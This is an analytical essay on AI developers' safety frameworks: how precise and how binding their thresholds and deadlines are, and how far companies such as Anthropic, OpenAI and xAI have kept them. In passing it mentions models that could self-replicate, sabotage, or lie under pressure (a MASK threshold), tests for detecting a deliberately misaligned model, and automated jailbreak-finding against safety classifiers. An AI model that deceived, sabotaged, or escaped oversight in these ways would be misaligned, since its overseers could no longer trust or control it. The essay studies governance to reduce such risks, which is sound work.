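# Whether AI safety frameworks should include dated, binding thresholds

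## What is a safety framework, and what would a date or a number add to it?

A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer sets out how it will assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models. Anthropic (2023), the company behind the Claude models, wrote its first framework for risks that could cause thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and left bias and misinformation to other parts of its work. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, surveyed twelve frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The dangers these frameworks most often cover are help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and AI systems that speed up AI research.

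A safety framework has to cover models that nobody has built yet. The developer promises safeguards once a model becomes dangerous enough to need them, so it has to define that point in advance. It can use a date, a test score or a description in words, and it can leave itself more or less freedom to change the definition later.

There is now a debate in American politics about how exact and how firm such promises should be. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an outline for federal legislation that included mandatory safety thresholds and, as Common Dreams reported in *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), a possible waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could help build its successors. A few hours later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed flexible limits on how far an AI system could surpass human intelligence,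 according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

### The first framework

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 19 September 2023. Anthropic says it was the first major AI company to publish such a policy, and credits the idea to the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR.

The policy defines a series of AI Safety Levels, modeled on the biosafety levels that the US government sets for work with dangerous organisms. A chess program is at level 1. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at level 2 because such a model might give some information about biological weapons that a search engine would not, but too unreliably to be useful. A model reaches level 3 if access to it would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it shows early signs of being able to copy itself and keep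 running on its own. For level 3, Anthropic promised security good enough that criminal and terrorist groups would be unlikely to steal the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). It also promised not to release the model until expert testers had tried and failed to get seriously dangerous help from it. If its models became too capable for its safeguards, it would pause training or delay release. Anthropic did not define level 4, but promised to do so before it first trained a level 3 model.

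The rules for testing were more exact. Anthropic would test a model every time its "effective compute" grew fourfold, and also every three months to catch gains from better tools and fine-tuning. Effective compute is a measure of training effort that counts better methods as if they were extra computing power. Anthropic aimed to have the tests trip early, at about a sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become a real concern. A model that just missed tripping a test at one check could then grow only fourfold before the next, so it would still be below that level.

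Under Anthropic's first policy, if a model triggered a test before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic had to stop training while staff worked out whether the test had been too cautious. If it had, Anthropic would write new tests and amend the policy before resuming training. Otherwise, training stayed paused until the safeguards were in place. The numbers in the policy mostly set when to test models. Anthropic described what counted as dangerous in words, except for self-replication, where it set a threshold of 50 per cent success on a listed set of tasks.

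### How an if-then commitment works

The levels and tests are based on a conditional promise: if a model can do X, safeguard Y must be in place, and the developer will delay the model if Y is not ready. Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) calls this an if-then commitment and works through one case in detail.

Karnofsky's example is the risk that a chatbot could take the place of an expert adviser and talk a novice through making a biological or chemical weapon. The developer first defines a tripwire, his term for the ability that would make the risk real. Here it is the ability to give advice good enough that a malicious user would have a substantial chance of success. The developer then tests new models for signs of that ability. If a model has it, the developer must ensure that even a determined user reliably fails to extract the advice. The developer must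 also make it highly unlikely that a terrorist group could obtain the weights, because anyone who has them can undo the model's training to refuse. A developer that cannot meet both conditions should not release the model or even store it. Developers cannot test the ability directly, because that would mean making and releasing a weapon, so they use easier tests, such as questions about biology. They can leave a margin by acting when a model does well on these tests, before it clearly has the dangerous ability.

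This promise contains no date, which is much of its appeal. Someone who expects the ability next year can agree to it, and so can someone who doubts it will ever come, since the doubter would have to do little more than the testing. Dates are used only in planning. A developer that expects the ability in a certain number of years can work backwards to decide when its safeguards must be ready, which Karnofsky counted among the benefits of this kind of promise. A dated commitment would make that forecast, or a plan based on it, part of the promise itself.

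### From one company to an industry

On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to publish safety frameworks if they had not already done so. The companies included Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and China's Zhipu.ai, as the UK government announced in *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024).

Under these Frontier AI Safety Commitments, archived in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company would set out thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless reduced. It would explain how it chose them and what it would do if a model reached them. If no safeguard could keep the risk below a threshold, the company would not develop or deploy the model. Companies could define their thresholds by what a model can do, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting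 in which people use the model. The text gives no numbers for any of these, but requires that it be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold.

It does set a deadline, the AI summit in France in early 2025, and it lets companies change their approach as the science develops, provided that they publish their reasons. Judging by the list in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, several signatories missed the deadline.

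In December 2025, METR compared twelve published frameworks. Nine contained capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that call for stated safeguards. Nine contained conditions for halting deployment, eight contained conditions for halting development, and nine covered when or how often the company would test its models. The frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft had all four elements, and Cohere's had none. All twelve frameworks included arrangements for updates.

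METR counted whether each framework included an element, not how strict that element was. For example, METR lists OpenAI among the companies with conditions for halting deployment. In the passages that METR quotes, an internal advisory group can find OpenAI's safeguards insufficient, but the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision and may accept the remaining risk. Testing schedules also vary. In METR's extracts, only Anthropic, Microsoft and the South Korean company Naver tied tests to the calendar, while most of the others tied them to events such as a planned release. Anthropic has since replaced the version of its policy that METR counted.

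### Kinds of trigger

A trigger is the observable event that sets off a committed action. The dispute over dates and numbers concerns five kinds of trigger. The sample clauses in this table are invented.

| Kind of trigger | Invented sample clause |
|---|---|
| Deadline | "By 30 June 2027 we will keep the weights of our most capable model on machines with no connection to the internet." |
| Recurring interval | "We will test our most capable model for knowledge of biological weapons every three months." |
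| Waiting period | "We will not use a new model in our own AI research until 45 days after its training ends." |
| Numerical threshold | "If a model completes more than 40 per cent of a fixed set of hacking exercises, we will offer it only to vetted customers." |
| Threshold in words | "If a model can give a novice substantial help with a serious cyberattack, we will offer it only to vetted customers." |

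Anyone can tell when a deadline has arrived, and often whether the developer has met it, without access to the model. But the deadline is fixed regardless of what models can do by then, so the safeguard may be in place a year before the danger arises or a year after.

Repeating assessments at a set interval limits how old a developer's evidence can get. Microsoft committed to initial checks at least every six months. Naver aimed for an assessment each quarter, or sooner if a system's performance had grown sixfold. Like Anthropic's fourfold rule of 2023, Naver's exception covers cases where systems improve too quickly for the regular schedule.

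A waiting period begins with an event and ends after a fixed time. Anthropic plans to try waiting 14 days after it finishes training an advanced model before using that model in research on future ones, according to the Greek outlet InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). The delay gives people time to examine the model. On its own, it does not require them to find anything out, and it ends whether or not they have finished.

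Numerical thresholds differ in what they measure. Magic, which builds coding models, chose a score of 50 per cent on LiveCodeBench, a public test of programming skill. If a model passed that score, Magic would have to add a full set of tests for dangerous abilities to its policy before developing such models much further. Elon Musk's company xAI decided that a model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry to be released. Magic's threshold measures general skill and xAI's measures how well the safeguards work, but neither directly measures what a malicious user could achieve.

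Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a brief from an industry body, describes the same difficulty. Developers can easily count the computing power that went into a model, but that count is a poor guide to danger because better methods can produce a risky model with less computing power. A limit on risk itself would be the most direct. Aviation regulators set such limits, for instance on the probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour, but AI has too little historical data to support a similar estimate. The Forum regards capability thresholds as a workable compromise and finds them the most common type in use.

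Most capability thresholds are written in words rather than numbers. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" level for biology, for example, if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Microsoft chose thresholds in words because it wanted flexibility while understanding of the risks is still developing. Words can describe the harm that people fear, but someone then has to judge whether a model fits the description, and two honest experts could disagree about whether the same model gives "substantial help". With a numerical threshold, a score of 41 per cent on the invented hacking exercises is enough to settle whether the developer must act.

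### Degrees of binding

A commitment is binding to the extent that the developer faces consequences for breaking or changing it. These can come from the law, a contract, an outside body that withholds approval, or a damaged reputation.

The weakest commitment is a target, a published goal that the developer says it may miss without breaking its policy. Naver's quarterly assessments are close to this, since Naver calls them a goal.

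A policy that the company can rewrite alone binds it somewhat more. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* described the company's 2023 policy as a set of protocols that it was "unilaterally adopting". Changes needed board approval, after consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, another of Anthropic's governing bodies. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic conceded to VentureBeat that board approval could slow the response to new dangers, but he thought it necessary because a company that tests its own models is tempted to make the tests too easy. Anthropic also reserved the right to loosen the rules substantially in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state's reckless pursuit of AI. The board could reject changes that managers wanted, and public notice of each change put the company's reputation at stake, but nobody outside Anthropic had a veto.

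A policy that the developer cannot change without outside approval is stronger. The Seoul signatories agreed to take input on their thresholds from governments and other trusted parties, but they did not agree to require approval. A developer could go further by contract, for instance by giving an independent evaluator the right to refuse any change to a threshold.

Law is among the strongest ways to bind a developer to a promise, but it need not set the promise's content. California's Senate Bill 53, which METR quotes, requires large developers to comply with their published frameworks but lets them define the thresholds. Amodei's outline, as InfoCom describes it, would go further by creating a power to block a model's training or use if its abilities passed certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Prize winner, welcomed the Seoul commitments in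 the UK government's announcement but said that other regulatory measures would have to accompany them.

### Two separate questions

The proposal for dated, binding thresholds raises two questions that can be answered separately. Should the trigger be precise enough for an outsider to tell whether it has been met? And should it be hard to change once the developer has published it?

How precise a commitment is and how hard it is to change are separate matters. Anthropic's 14-day waiting period is precise, but Anthropic chose it and can drop it. A hypothetical statute against releasing any model that poses "an unreasonable danger to the public" would be hard to change but imprecise. If Congress took up Amodei's idea and wrote 60 days into law, that trigger would be both precise and hard to change. Many existing commitments are neither. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With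 the Same Ambition and Urgency*, described them as often relatively vague, and as first versions that companies should try out and keep improving.

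## Which dates and numbers have developers published, and have they kept them?

Anthropic has published far more dates than OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. The dates it treats as commitments are mostly deadlines for reports and reviews. Its dates for stronger security and monitoring are targets, which it can postpone or withdraw without breaking its policy. The other four companies' frameworks are mainly qualitative, though xAI set two numerical limits on how its models behave.

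### Anthropic's commitments

In version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July 2026, Anthropic promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers what the company's models can do, what protects against misuse or sabotage, and why Anthropic thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk. Anthropic published the first one in February 2026.

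Other time limits are meant to keep the information current. Each report must cover Anthropic's models as they stood no more than 30 days before publication. Anthropic must also publish an analysis within 30 days of concluding, between reports, that a model in use inside the company poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than any model it has analyzed in public. The rule doesn't limit how long Anthropic may take to reach that conclusion.

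Under the policy, a third party checks about once a year whether Anthropic has followed its main procedures, and the board hears every quarter about staff reports of possible violations. Anthropic must show the unredacted Risk Report to at least 200 employees. When it uses an outside reviewer, it asks the reviewer for public comments within 30 days. It has to use one only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for a review, or if a report covers a model above Anthropic's threshold for automated research and the public version leaves out important information.

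That threshold has the most detailed numbers in the policy. Anthropic's models cross it if they could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of what those employees cost. They also cross it if AI progress has doubled in speed, automation is a plausible cause, and the trend seems likely to lead to even faster progress. Anthropic compares the speed with both the rate it would otherwise expect and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI.

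In the policy's example of doubling, developers in a normal year use three times as much computing power and their methods become three times as efficient, so effective compute grows by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one, so effective compute would grow by a factor of 9 × 9 = 81.

If a model crosses the threshold, Anthropic plans to pursue security and monitoring goals and to have at least one outside expert review its Risk Reports. Crossing the threshold does not in itself oblige the company to stop, and it promises to delay development only in certain competitive situations. For example, if it has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.

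Anthropic has revised this threshold twice since introducing it in February 2026. In April it clarified that the threshold meant the speed of AI progress, since some readers had taken it to mean researchers' productivity. In July it decided that steady progress would not meet the threshold, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, as reported in The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Under the July wording, help of that size would not meet the threshold unless overall progress had also sped up.

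### Anthropic's targets

Anthropic keeps its dated safety goals in a document separate from its policy, the Frontier Safety Roadmap. In the policy, it calls them "not hard commitments but rather public goals" and promises to grade its progress openly. It hopes that public dates will make departments cooperate on work that might otherwise lose out to commercial priorities.

In the version of 19 October 2026, Anthropic (2026) lists five goals with future dates:

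- By 15 December 2026, it will publish a proposal on how governments can support embedded evaluators, who are independent testers with unusually deep access to a developer's models and internal information.
- By 1 January 2027, it aims to have a system that can investigate misuse of its models with little or no human involvement, starting with possible cyberattacks.
- By the same day, it aims to keep central records of all its critical AI development work and have AI search them for signs of theft, sabotage or other threats.
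- By 15 January 2027, it will publish a proposal for governments on the pace of AI development, or explain why it decided against one.
- By 1 July 2027, it aims to complete "a strong majority" of a list of security improvements.

Anyone will be able to check whether the two policy papers exist. Amodei had already outlined legislation on both subjects in his 30 November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The security goal is much harder to check from outside because Anthropic does not define what counts as a strong majority, and it redacts parts of the public Roadmap to protect its defenses and intellectual property.

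The security goal may also come too late for the danger Anthropic describes. The company thinks it plausible that its systems could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. It expects to have achieved most of its Roadmap goals by then, but the target date for the security improvements is 1 July, which could be several months later.

Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund analyzed the new policy for the research organization GovAI in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. They point out that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. They suggest that it could have promised a minimum level of staffing or investment for the Roadmap goals. A developer can keep such a promise even if the research fails, so it has less excuse for setting only a target.

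Amodei announced two further numbers on 30 November, the 14-day waiting period and a delay of at least six weeks to the pretraining of Anthropic's next model. Pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage of training, had been due to begin in November and will now start in January at the earliest. According to The Straits Times, Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by then.

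### OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two levels of capability threshold. OpenAI commits not to release a model that reaches the "High" level until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At the "Critical" level, it also commits to having safeguards in place during development. Both are if-then commitments, and neither includes a date.

OpenAI (2026) published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, on 28 May to explain how its practices fit California's law and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act. Unlike the Preparedness Framework, it depends on legal thresholds for computing power. These thresholds determine which models the law covers and are not estimates of how dangerous a model is.

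In November, OpenAI gave another number when it described its safeguards for research. *Managing frontier AI risk* describes how OpenAI contains models in isolated computing environments (sandboxes) and monitors them before and after release. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI can stop a model's output in research work within 35 seconds of an instruction. This figure is precise enough to test, but it describes a safeguard OpenAI already has and doesn't specify what would make OpenAI give the instruction.

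Google DeepMind once had a testing schedule much like Anthropic's. Its first Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024, set a target of testing its models whenever effective compute had grown sixfold and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. The company also aimed to put the framework into practice by early 2025. According to METR's December 2025 survey, Google DeepMind was no longer among the companies that tied tests to the calendar.

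Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 also relies on words rather than numbers. Its central question is whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic outcome, meaning that people could not cause that outcome without the model.

xAI took the opposite approach in its framework of August 2025. Besides its limit of 1 in 20 on restricted questions, it required a model to lie in fewer than half of the cases on MASK, a test of whether a model will contradict its own beliefs under pressure. Anyone with the test results could apply these limits. They are also a reminder that a precise limit can be a lenient one, since a model could lie in 49 per cent of the cases and still pass.

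| Developer | Date, interval or number | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A Risk Report every 3 to 6 months | Commitment |
| Anthropic | An analysis within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks | Commitment |
| Anthropic | An outside check of its procedures about once a year | Commitment |
| Anthropic | Five Roadmap goals, due between 15 December 2026 and 1 July 2027 | Targets |
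| Anthropic | A 14-day wait before a new model helps to improve later ones | Voluntary step, announced in November 2026 |
| OpenAI | "High" and "Critical" thresholds, both in words | Commitment without a date or score |
| OpenAI | A stop within 35 seconds of an instruction | Description of a safeguard |
| Google DeepMind | Tests after sixfold growth in effective compute or three months of fine-tuning (2024) | Former target |
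| Meta | Thresholds in words (2025) | Commitment without a date or score |
| xAI | Answers to fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions; lies in fewer than half of MASK cases (2025) | Condition for release |

### How Anthropic kept its first promises

In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy. It had completed its latest quarterly round of testing three days late. It said the extra days had improved the tests by helping staff draw out more of what the models could do.

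A three-day delay hardly matters, but Anthropic responded by doubling the testing interval to six months. It explained that the shorter interval had pushed teams to test often at the expense of testing thoroughly and improving their methods. That argument is reasonable, and Anthropic kept the rule that it must also test whenever effective compute had grown fourfold, but it still loosened the time limit after missing it.

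Anthropic admitted to other shortfalls in the same review. Some tests had left out basic ways of getting a model to perform as well as it can, such as prompting it to reason step by step or choosing the best of several attempts. Anthropic had also replaced the tasks it used to test whether models could act autonomously, although its policy could be read as requiring Anthropic to amend it first.

The most serious problem concerned the sixfold safety margin in effective compute. In one area of risk, Anthropic had not designed its tests to establish that margin, and its methods could not make such predictions confidently, so it relied on observation and rough estimates. Anthropic could report to the day how late its tests were, but it could not work out how far it had missed the margin. It then replaced the margin with a general requirement to estimate how models would improve.

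Anthropic also did not keep its promise to define each safety level in advance. On 31 March 2025 it dropped the general commitment to have tests for the next level ready by the time it developed models at the current one. It said that dangerous abilities do not fall neatly into levels, and promised to reconsider all its capability thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4, its first model with level 3 safeguards.

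Anthropic's March revision set thresholds for the next stage. It added one for models that could substantially help a state's weapons program and split the one for AI research into two. But Anthropic dropped its promise to prepare the tests just as that promise was about to apply. On 14 May, shortly before the release, it also narrowed the level 3 security standard, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders or any insider working for a state. Anthropic argued that its level 3 safeguards were mainly meant for dangers that did not depend on an employee stealing the model.

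The largest change came on 24 February 2026, when Anthropic removed its promise to pause whenever its safeguards fell short, because it no longer thought one company should stop while its competitors carried on. It also stopped listing specific safeguards for future levels, which it had come to consider too rigid. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic did not lower the protections already in place.

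Anthropic has also kept promises that depend on events. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it was finding it harder to show that its models could not do a junior researcher's work. It promised a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable, and it published the one for Claude Opus 4.6 on 10 February 2026. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to working with embedded evaluators. The company published no deadline for this, and the work had begun by the end of November.

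### The Roadmap's first eight months

The Roadmap gives a better record of dated promises, because Anthropic logs every change to it. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) lists old goals with their target dates and, for many, how confident the company was of success. The table shows the goals Anthropic had closed by 19 October 2026 and lists the two parts of its second round of security research separately.

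| Goal | Target date when set | Result recorded by Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Write an internal report on how long to keep customers' data | 1 April 2026 | Finished on 29 March |
| Launch ambitious "moonshot" security research | 1 April 2026 | Met; logged on 2 April |
| List what an extremely secure research network would need | 15 May 2026 | Moved to 30 September, then "broadly" met |
| Build a prototype that links a model's output to its weights | 30 September 2026 | Met |
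| Publish policy proposals for managing AI risk | 1 July 2026 | Met, in Anthropic's view; logged on 8 July |
| Check training and behavior against Claude's constitution | 1 October 2026 | Partly done; retired on 19 October |
| Find jailbreaks better than outside testers can | 1 January 2027 | Met on 6 October 2026 |

Six of the seven entries ended in success by Anthropic's own account, one after a delay of four and a half months. That is a good record, but the goals differed a lot in difficulty. One required Anthropic only to write a report, which it had said it was highly confident of finishing, and another required it only to begin some projects.

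The goal on jailbreaks was harder, and Anthropic gave the most evidence for its success. A jailbreak is a way of getting a model past its safeguards. Anthropic pays outsiders who find jailbreaks, and it wanted an internal method at least as good at finding them as all those people combined. It had only moderate confidence that it would achieve this by January 2027.

Anthropic tested its automated system on eight questions about biological weapons, against three generations of the classifiers that screen for dangerous requests and answers. In the 24 resulting comparisons, the system beat the best human submission 23 times and tied once. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the human search had taken weeks or months. Critics can examine these numbers, although Anthropic ran the comparison and judged whether the result met its own test.

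The delayed goal came from a project to imitate, on a very small scale, how Anthropic would work under extreme security. On 5 May, ten days before the first stage was due, Anthropic (2026) moved the date to 30 September. It said it had moved the staff and money to its broader security improvements, which it expected to do more good. In October it reported that it had listed the controls it needed, built prototypes and begun using some controls. It had done little on the physical security in the original project. Anthropic concluded that it had "broadly achieved the substantive components", which is fair if physical security was a minor part of the project, but readers cannot easily tell from the public log whether it was.

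The goal that Anthropic retired concerned Claude's constitution, a public document on the character and principles that the company wants its models to have. Anthropic had planned to compare a sample of its training data with the constitution, assess each model's behavior and test whether its methods could detect a deliberately misaligned model. It kept the constitution up to date and built the assessments, but tested its detection methods less extensively than it had intended. It stopped running the training data comparison routinely because it had found nothing that existing reviews had missed.

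Anthropic logged the retirement 18 days after the target date, saying it was reconsidering which goals were most useful for alignment (the work of making AI systems behave as their developers intend). As a result, the October Roadmap had no dated alignment goal. The remaining commitment was to update the public constitution within 90 days of deploying a model trained on a new version, and Anthropic had loosened that too. Until July, the 90 days had started when Anthropic changed the constitution internally, which could be well before any deployment.

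Anthropic, which relies on public dates more than any other developer, also decided in May not to set a new goal on keeping customers' data, as it had reserved the right to do. It already had a major project on the subject under way and did not think another deadline would help.

### The Seoul deadline

The Seoul commitments gave all sixteen original signatories the same deadline for a safety framework, the Paris summit of 10 and 11 February 2025.

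In December 2025, ten months after the deadline, METR compared the frameworks of twelve companies. Ten were original signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI. The other two, Magic and Nvidia, joined the commitments later. The comparison includes no framework from the six remaining original signatories: IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai.

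The deadline seems to have hurried some of the other developers. Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI all published in roughly the first ten days of February 2025, which is hard to explain as a coincidence. This is the clearest case in this record of a date changing what several developers did. But the deadline could not ensure quality, and Cohere met it with a framework that had none of METR's four elements.

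xAI met the deadline with a draft, and promised a revised version within three months. TechCrunch reported in May 2025 that this second deadline had passed without one. The finished framework appeared in August, about three months late. Because xAI had given a date, journalists could point out the delay within days. I know of no formal penalty that followed.

### Pledges to the White House

In July 2023 seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, made eight voluntary pledges to the White House. Among other things, they promised to protect model weights, research the risks to society and have outsiders test their models. Nine more companies joined later.

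*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) graded all sixteen companies against a detailed scoring scheme based on the eight pledges, using what the companies had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and eleven of the sixteen scored zero.

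A zero in this study means that the researchers found no public evidence. A company may have guarded its weights well without saying how, since details could help a thief. The study is therefore stronger evidence about openness than about security. It also cannot show whether companies acted on time, because the pledges set few dates. Researchers must decide what would count as keeping a vague pledge before they can assess it.

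### Scores for the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray, Campos and colleagues, 2025) graded the texts of twelve frameworks on 65 criteria based on risk management in industries where failures can kill people. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyzes and reduces risks, and how it organizes responsibility for them. Scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52 per cent.

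Two of the most common gaps Stelling and colleagues found were that companies generally did not state numerically how much risk they would accept and did not specify the capability thresholds at which they would pause development. The second finding seems to conflict with METR's count of eight frameworks with conditions for halting development, probably because METR counted any such condition, while Stelling and colleagues counted only specific ones.

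The scores are low partly because of the standard chosen. Someone who thinks AI risk cannot yet be quantified would not mark a framework down for omitting numbers. The scores also measure only what companies wrote, so a developer could raise its score by publishing a strict framework and then ignore it. Even so, the 52 per cent figure matters because it shows that developers could have improved their frameworks considerably just by borrowing from one another.

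### OpenAI's dates for capability and for safety

OpenAI's best-known dated safety promise came before its framework. In July 2023 it set up a team called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. OpenAI aimed to solve the core technical problems within four years, and said it would dedicate 20 per cent of the computing power it had already secured to the effort over that period.

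The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and divided its work among other groups. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune soon reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team had never received the promised 20 per cent and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests.

The promise was hard to enforce because OpenAI did not publish how much computing power it had in July 2023, so outsiders did not know what 20 per cent amounted to. OpenAI also did not publish a yearly schedule, so it could have allocated almost none of it in the first year and still claimed to be on course for 2027. Quarterly amounts, confirmed by an outside auditor, would have exposed the problem much sooner.

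OpenAI has since set dated goals for what its systems will be able to do. In October 2025 Altman announced that the company aimed to have an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. In *Research acceleration*, published in September 2026, OpenAI said that by its own measurements it had reached the first goal. These dates are targets too, and Altman had warned that the company might miss them. But because they are public, employees and investors know what the company is trying to achieve and when.

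OpenAI's recent safety goals are less definite. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI argued that developers should have to document safety before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally, they would write a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough. OpenAI called this an "aspirational north star" and said it was working on a framework, but did not say when it would finish.

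OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* promised concrete proposals for pacing AI development "soon". The company also undertook to work with other developers on common standards and to promote international agreement on when development should slow or stop. Altman and Brockman published a proposal on 30 November. According to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), they want the first shared threshold to depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model. They would use perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, together with other tests. The numbers have yet to be set, and other developers would have to agree on them.

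OpenAI does not date its safety goals as firmly as its capability goals. This may have an innocent explanation, since a company can often tell when a system has completed a research task but may not know how long it will take to make a more capable system safe. Anthropic faces the same uncertainty, yet it publishes target dates for safety work and notes how likely it is to succeed. OpenAI could do the same without making its goals more binding.

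Both companies have delayed their own model development even without a published date. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 to work on safety and security, and Anthropic postponed pretraining two months later. Amodei said no safety incident prompted Anthropic's delay, which let the company move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems. Both decisions were discretionary, and neither company had published a trigger that would have let outsiders predict them. OpenAI later cited the competitive disadvantage of its pause as a reason for common standards, which would let a developer be cautious without losing ground to its rivals.

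## Why would a developer fix its triggers in advance?

A developer can be cautious without a rule, as OpenAI and Anthropic were in the autumn of 2026. If it stays free to choose, it can do whatever a rule would have required, or something better if circumstances have changed. Supporters of fixed triggers give four reasons for giving up some of that freedom: a developer with rivals close behind may abandon its plans, outsiders need something they can check, safeguards take a long time to build, and competitors need a common point at which to stop.

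### Plans that a developer will want to drop

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that a government can make the best choice at every moment and still end up with a worse result than if it had followed a rule. This problem is called time inconsistency, and it arises when a plan is best at the time someone makes it, but the same person will prefer to drop it when the time comes to carry it out. Fischer (1988) recalled that the case for monetary rules had looked weak until 1977, because a central bank could always adopt a good policy without a rule.

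One of their examples is a flood plain where nobody ought to build. Once houses stand there, the government does best to protect them with dams and levees. People foresee this, so they build, and the public pays for the protection. A law against building would have avoided both the houses and the expense. The government was not shortsighted, and its goals never changed. Its later decision (π₂) influenced people's earlier choice to build (x₁) because they expected it. But x₁ had already happened by the time the government decided, so it left that influence out of its calculation. Waiting to decide gives the best result only if π₂ has no effect on x₁, or if x₁ makes no difference to the outcome.

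A developer could get into the same position. Suppose its investors and sales staff expect it to release every model on schedule, whether or not the safeguards are ready. They sign contracts on that basis, and by the release date a delay has become so expensive that releasing the model looks like the better choice. A firm rule would have led them to make plans that allowed for delays, but only if they had believed the developer would follow it. A developer with a record of rewriting its policy would get little of this benefit.

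In Kydland and Prescott's account, the problem arises from what other people expect. It can also arise because the decision-maker's own preferences change. In *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, Schelling (1982) said, "I now prefer to frustrate my later preferences," and gave the example of asking for a hotel room without a television because he knew he would want to watch the late movie.

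A developer's version might look like this, with invented numbers. Today the company expects that delaying its next model would cost 10 and avert an expected loss of 15, so it plans to delay. By the time the model is ready, rivals have almost caught up and the delay would cost 20. The company now prefers to release the model, by a margin of 20 − 15 = 5. If it had promised to delay and faced a penalty of more than 5 for breaking that promise, it would still delay. The table uses a penalty of 6 and adds a case in which rivals are no closer than before but new tests show that the model is less dangerous than the company had feared.

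| Situation | Cost of delay | Expected loss averted | Choice without a penalty | Choice with a penalty of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 10 | 15 | Delay, by 5 | Delay |
| Later, with rivals close behind | 20 | 15 | Release, by 5 | Delay, by 1 |
| Later, with better evidence | 10 | 5 | Release, by 5 | Delay, by 1 |

The penalty has the same effect in both later cases, but a promise helps only if the company's later preference comes from pressure, and does harm if it comes from better information. When rivals are close behind, the penalty holds the company to a plan it made before it was under pressure. When the company has better evidence, the penalty forces it to spend 10 to avert a loss of 5. Schelling made a similar distinction. Someone who books a ski holiday eight months ahead wants next winter's preferences to decide the matter, so he has no reason to bind himself against them.

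Competitive pressure and new information can be hard to tell apart. When rivals catch up, much of the extra cost of a delay is business that they would win, which hurts the company more than the public. But if a rival has already released an equally dangerous model, a delay also prevents less harm, so the 15 in the example should fall. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause that, according to TechRider's *Manipularea și dezinformarea, eliminate de OpenAI din lista riscurilor critice*, a Romanian summary of reporting by Fortune, left open the possibility of releasing a model with critical risk if a competitor had released a similar one. Such a clause suspends the promise when the temptation to break it is greatest, though it may also reflect a real change in what a delay can achieve.

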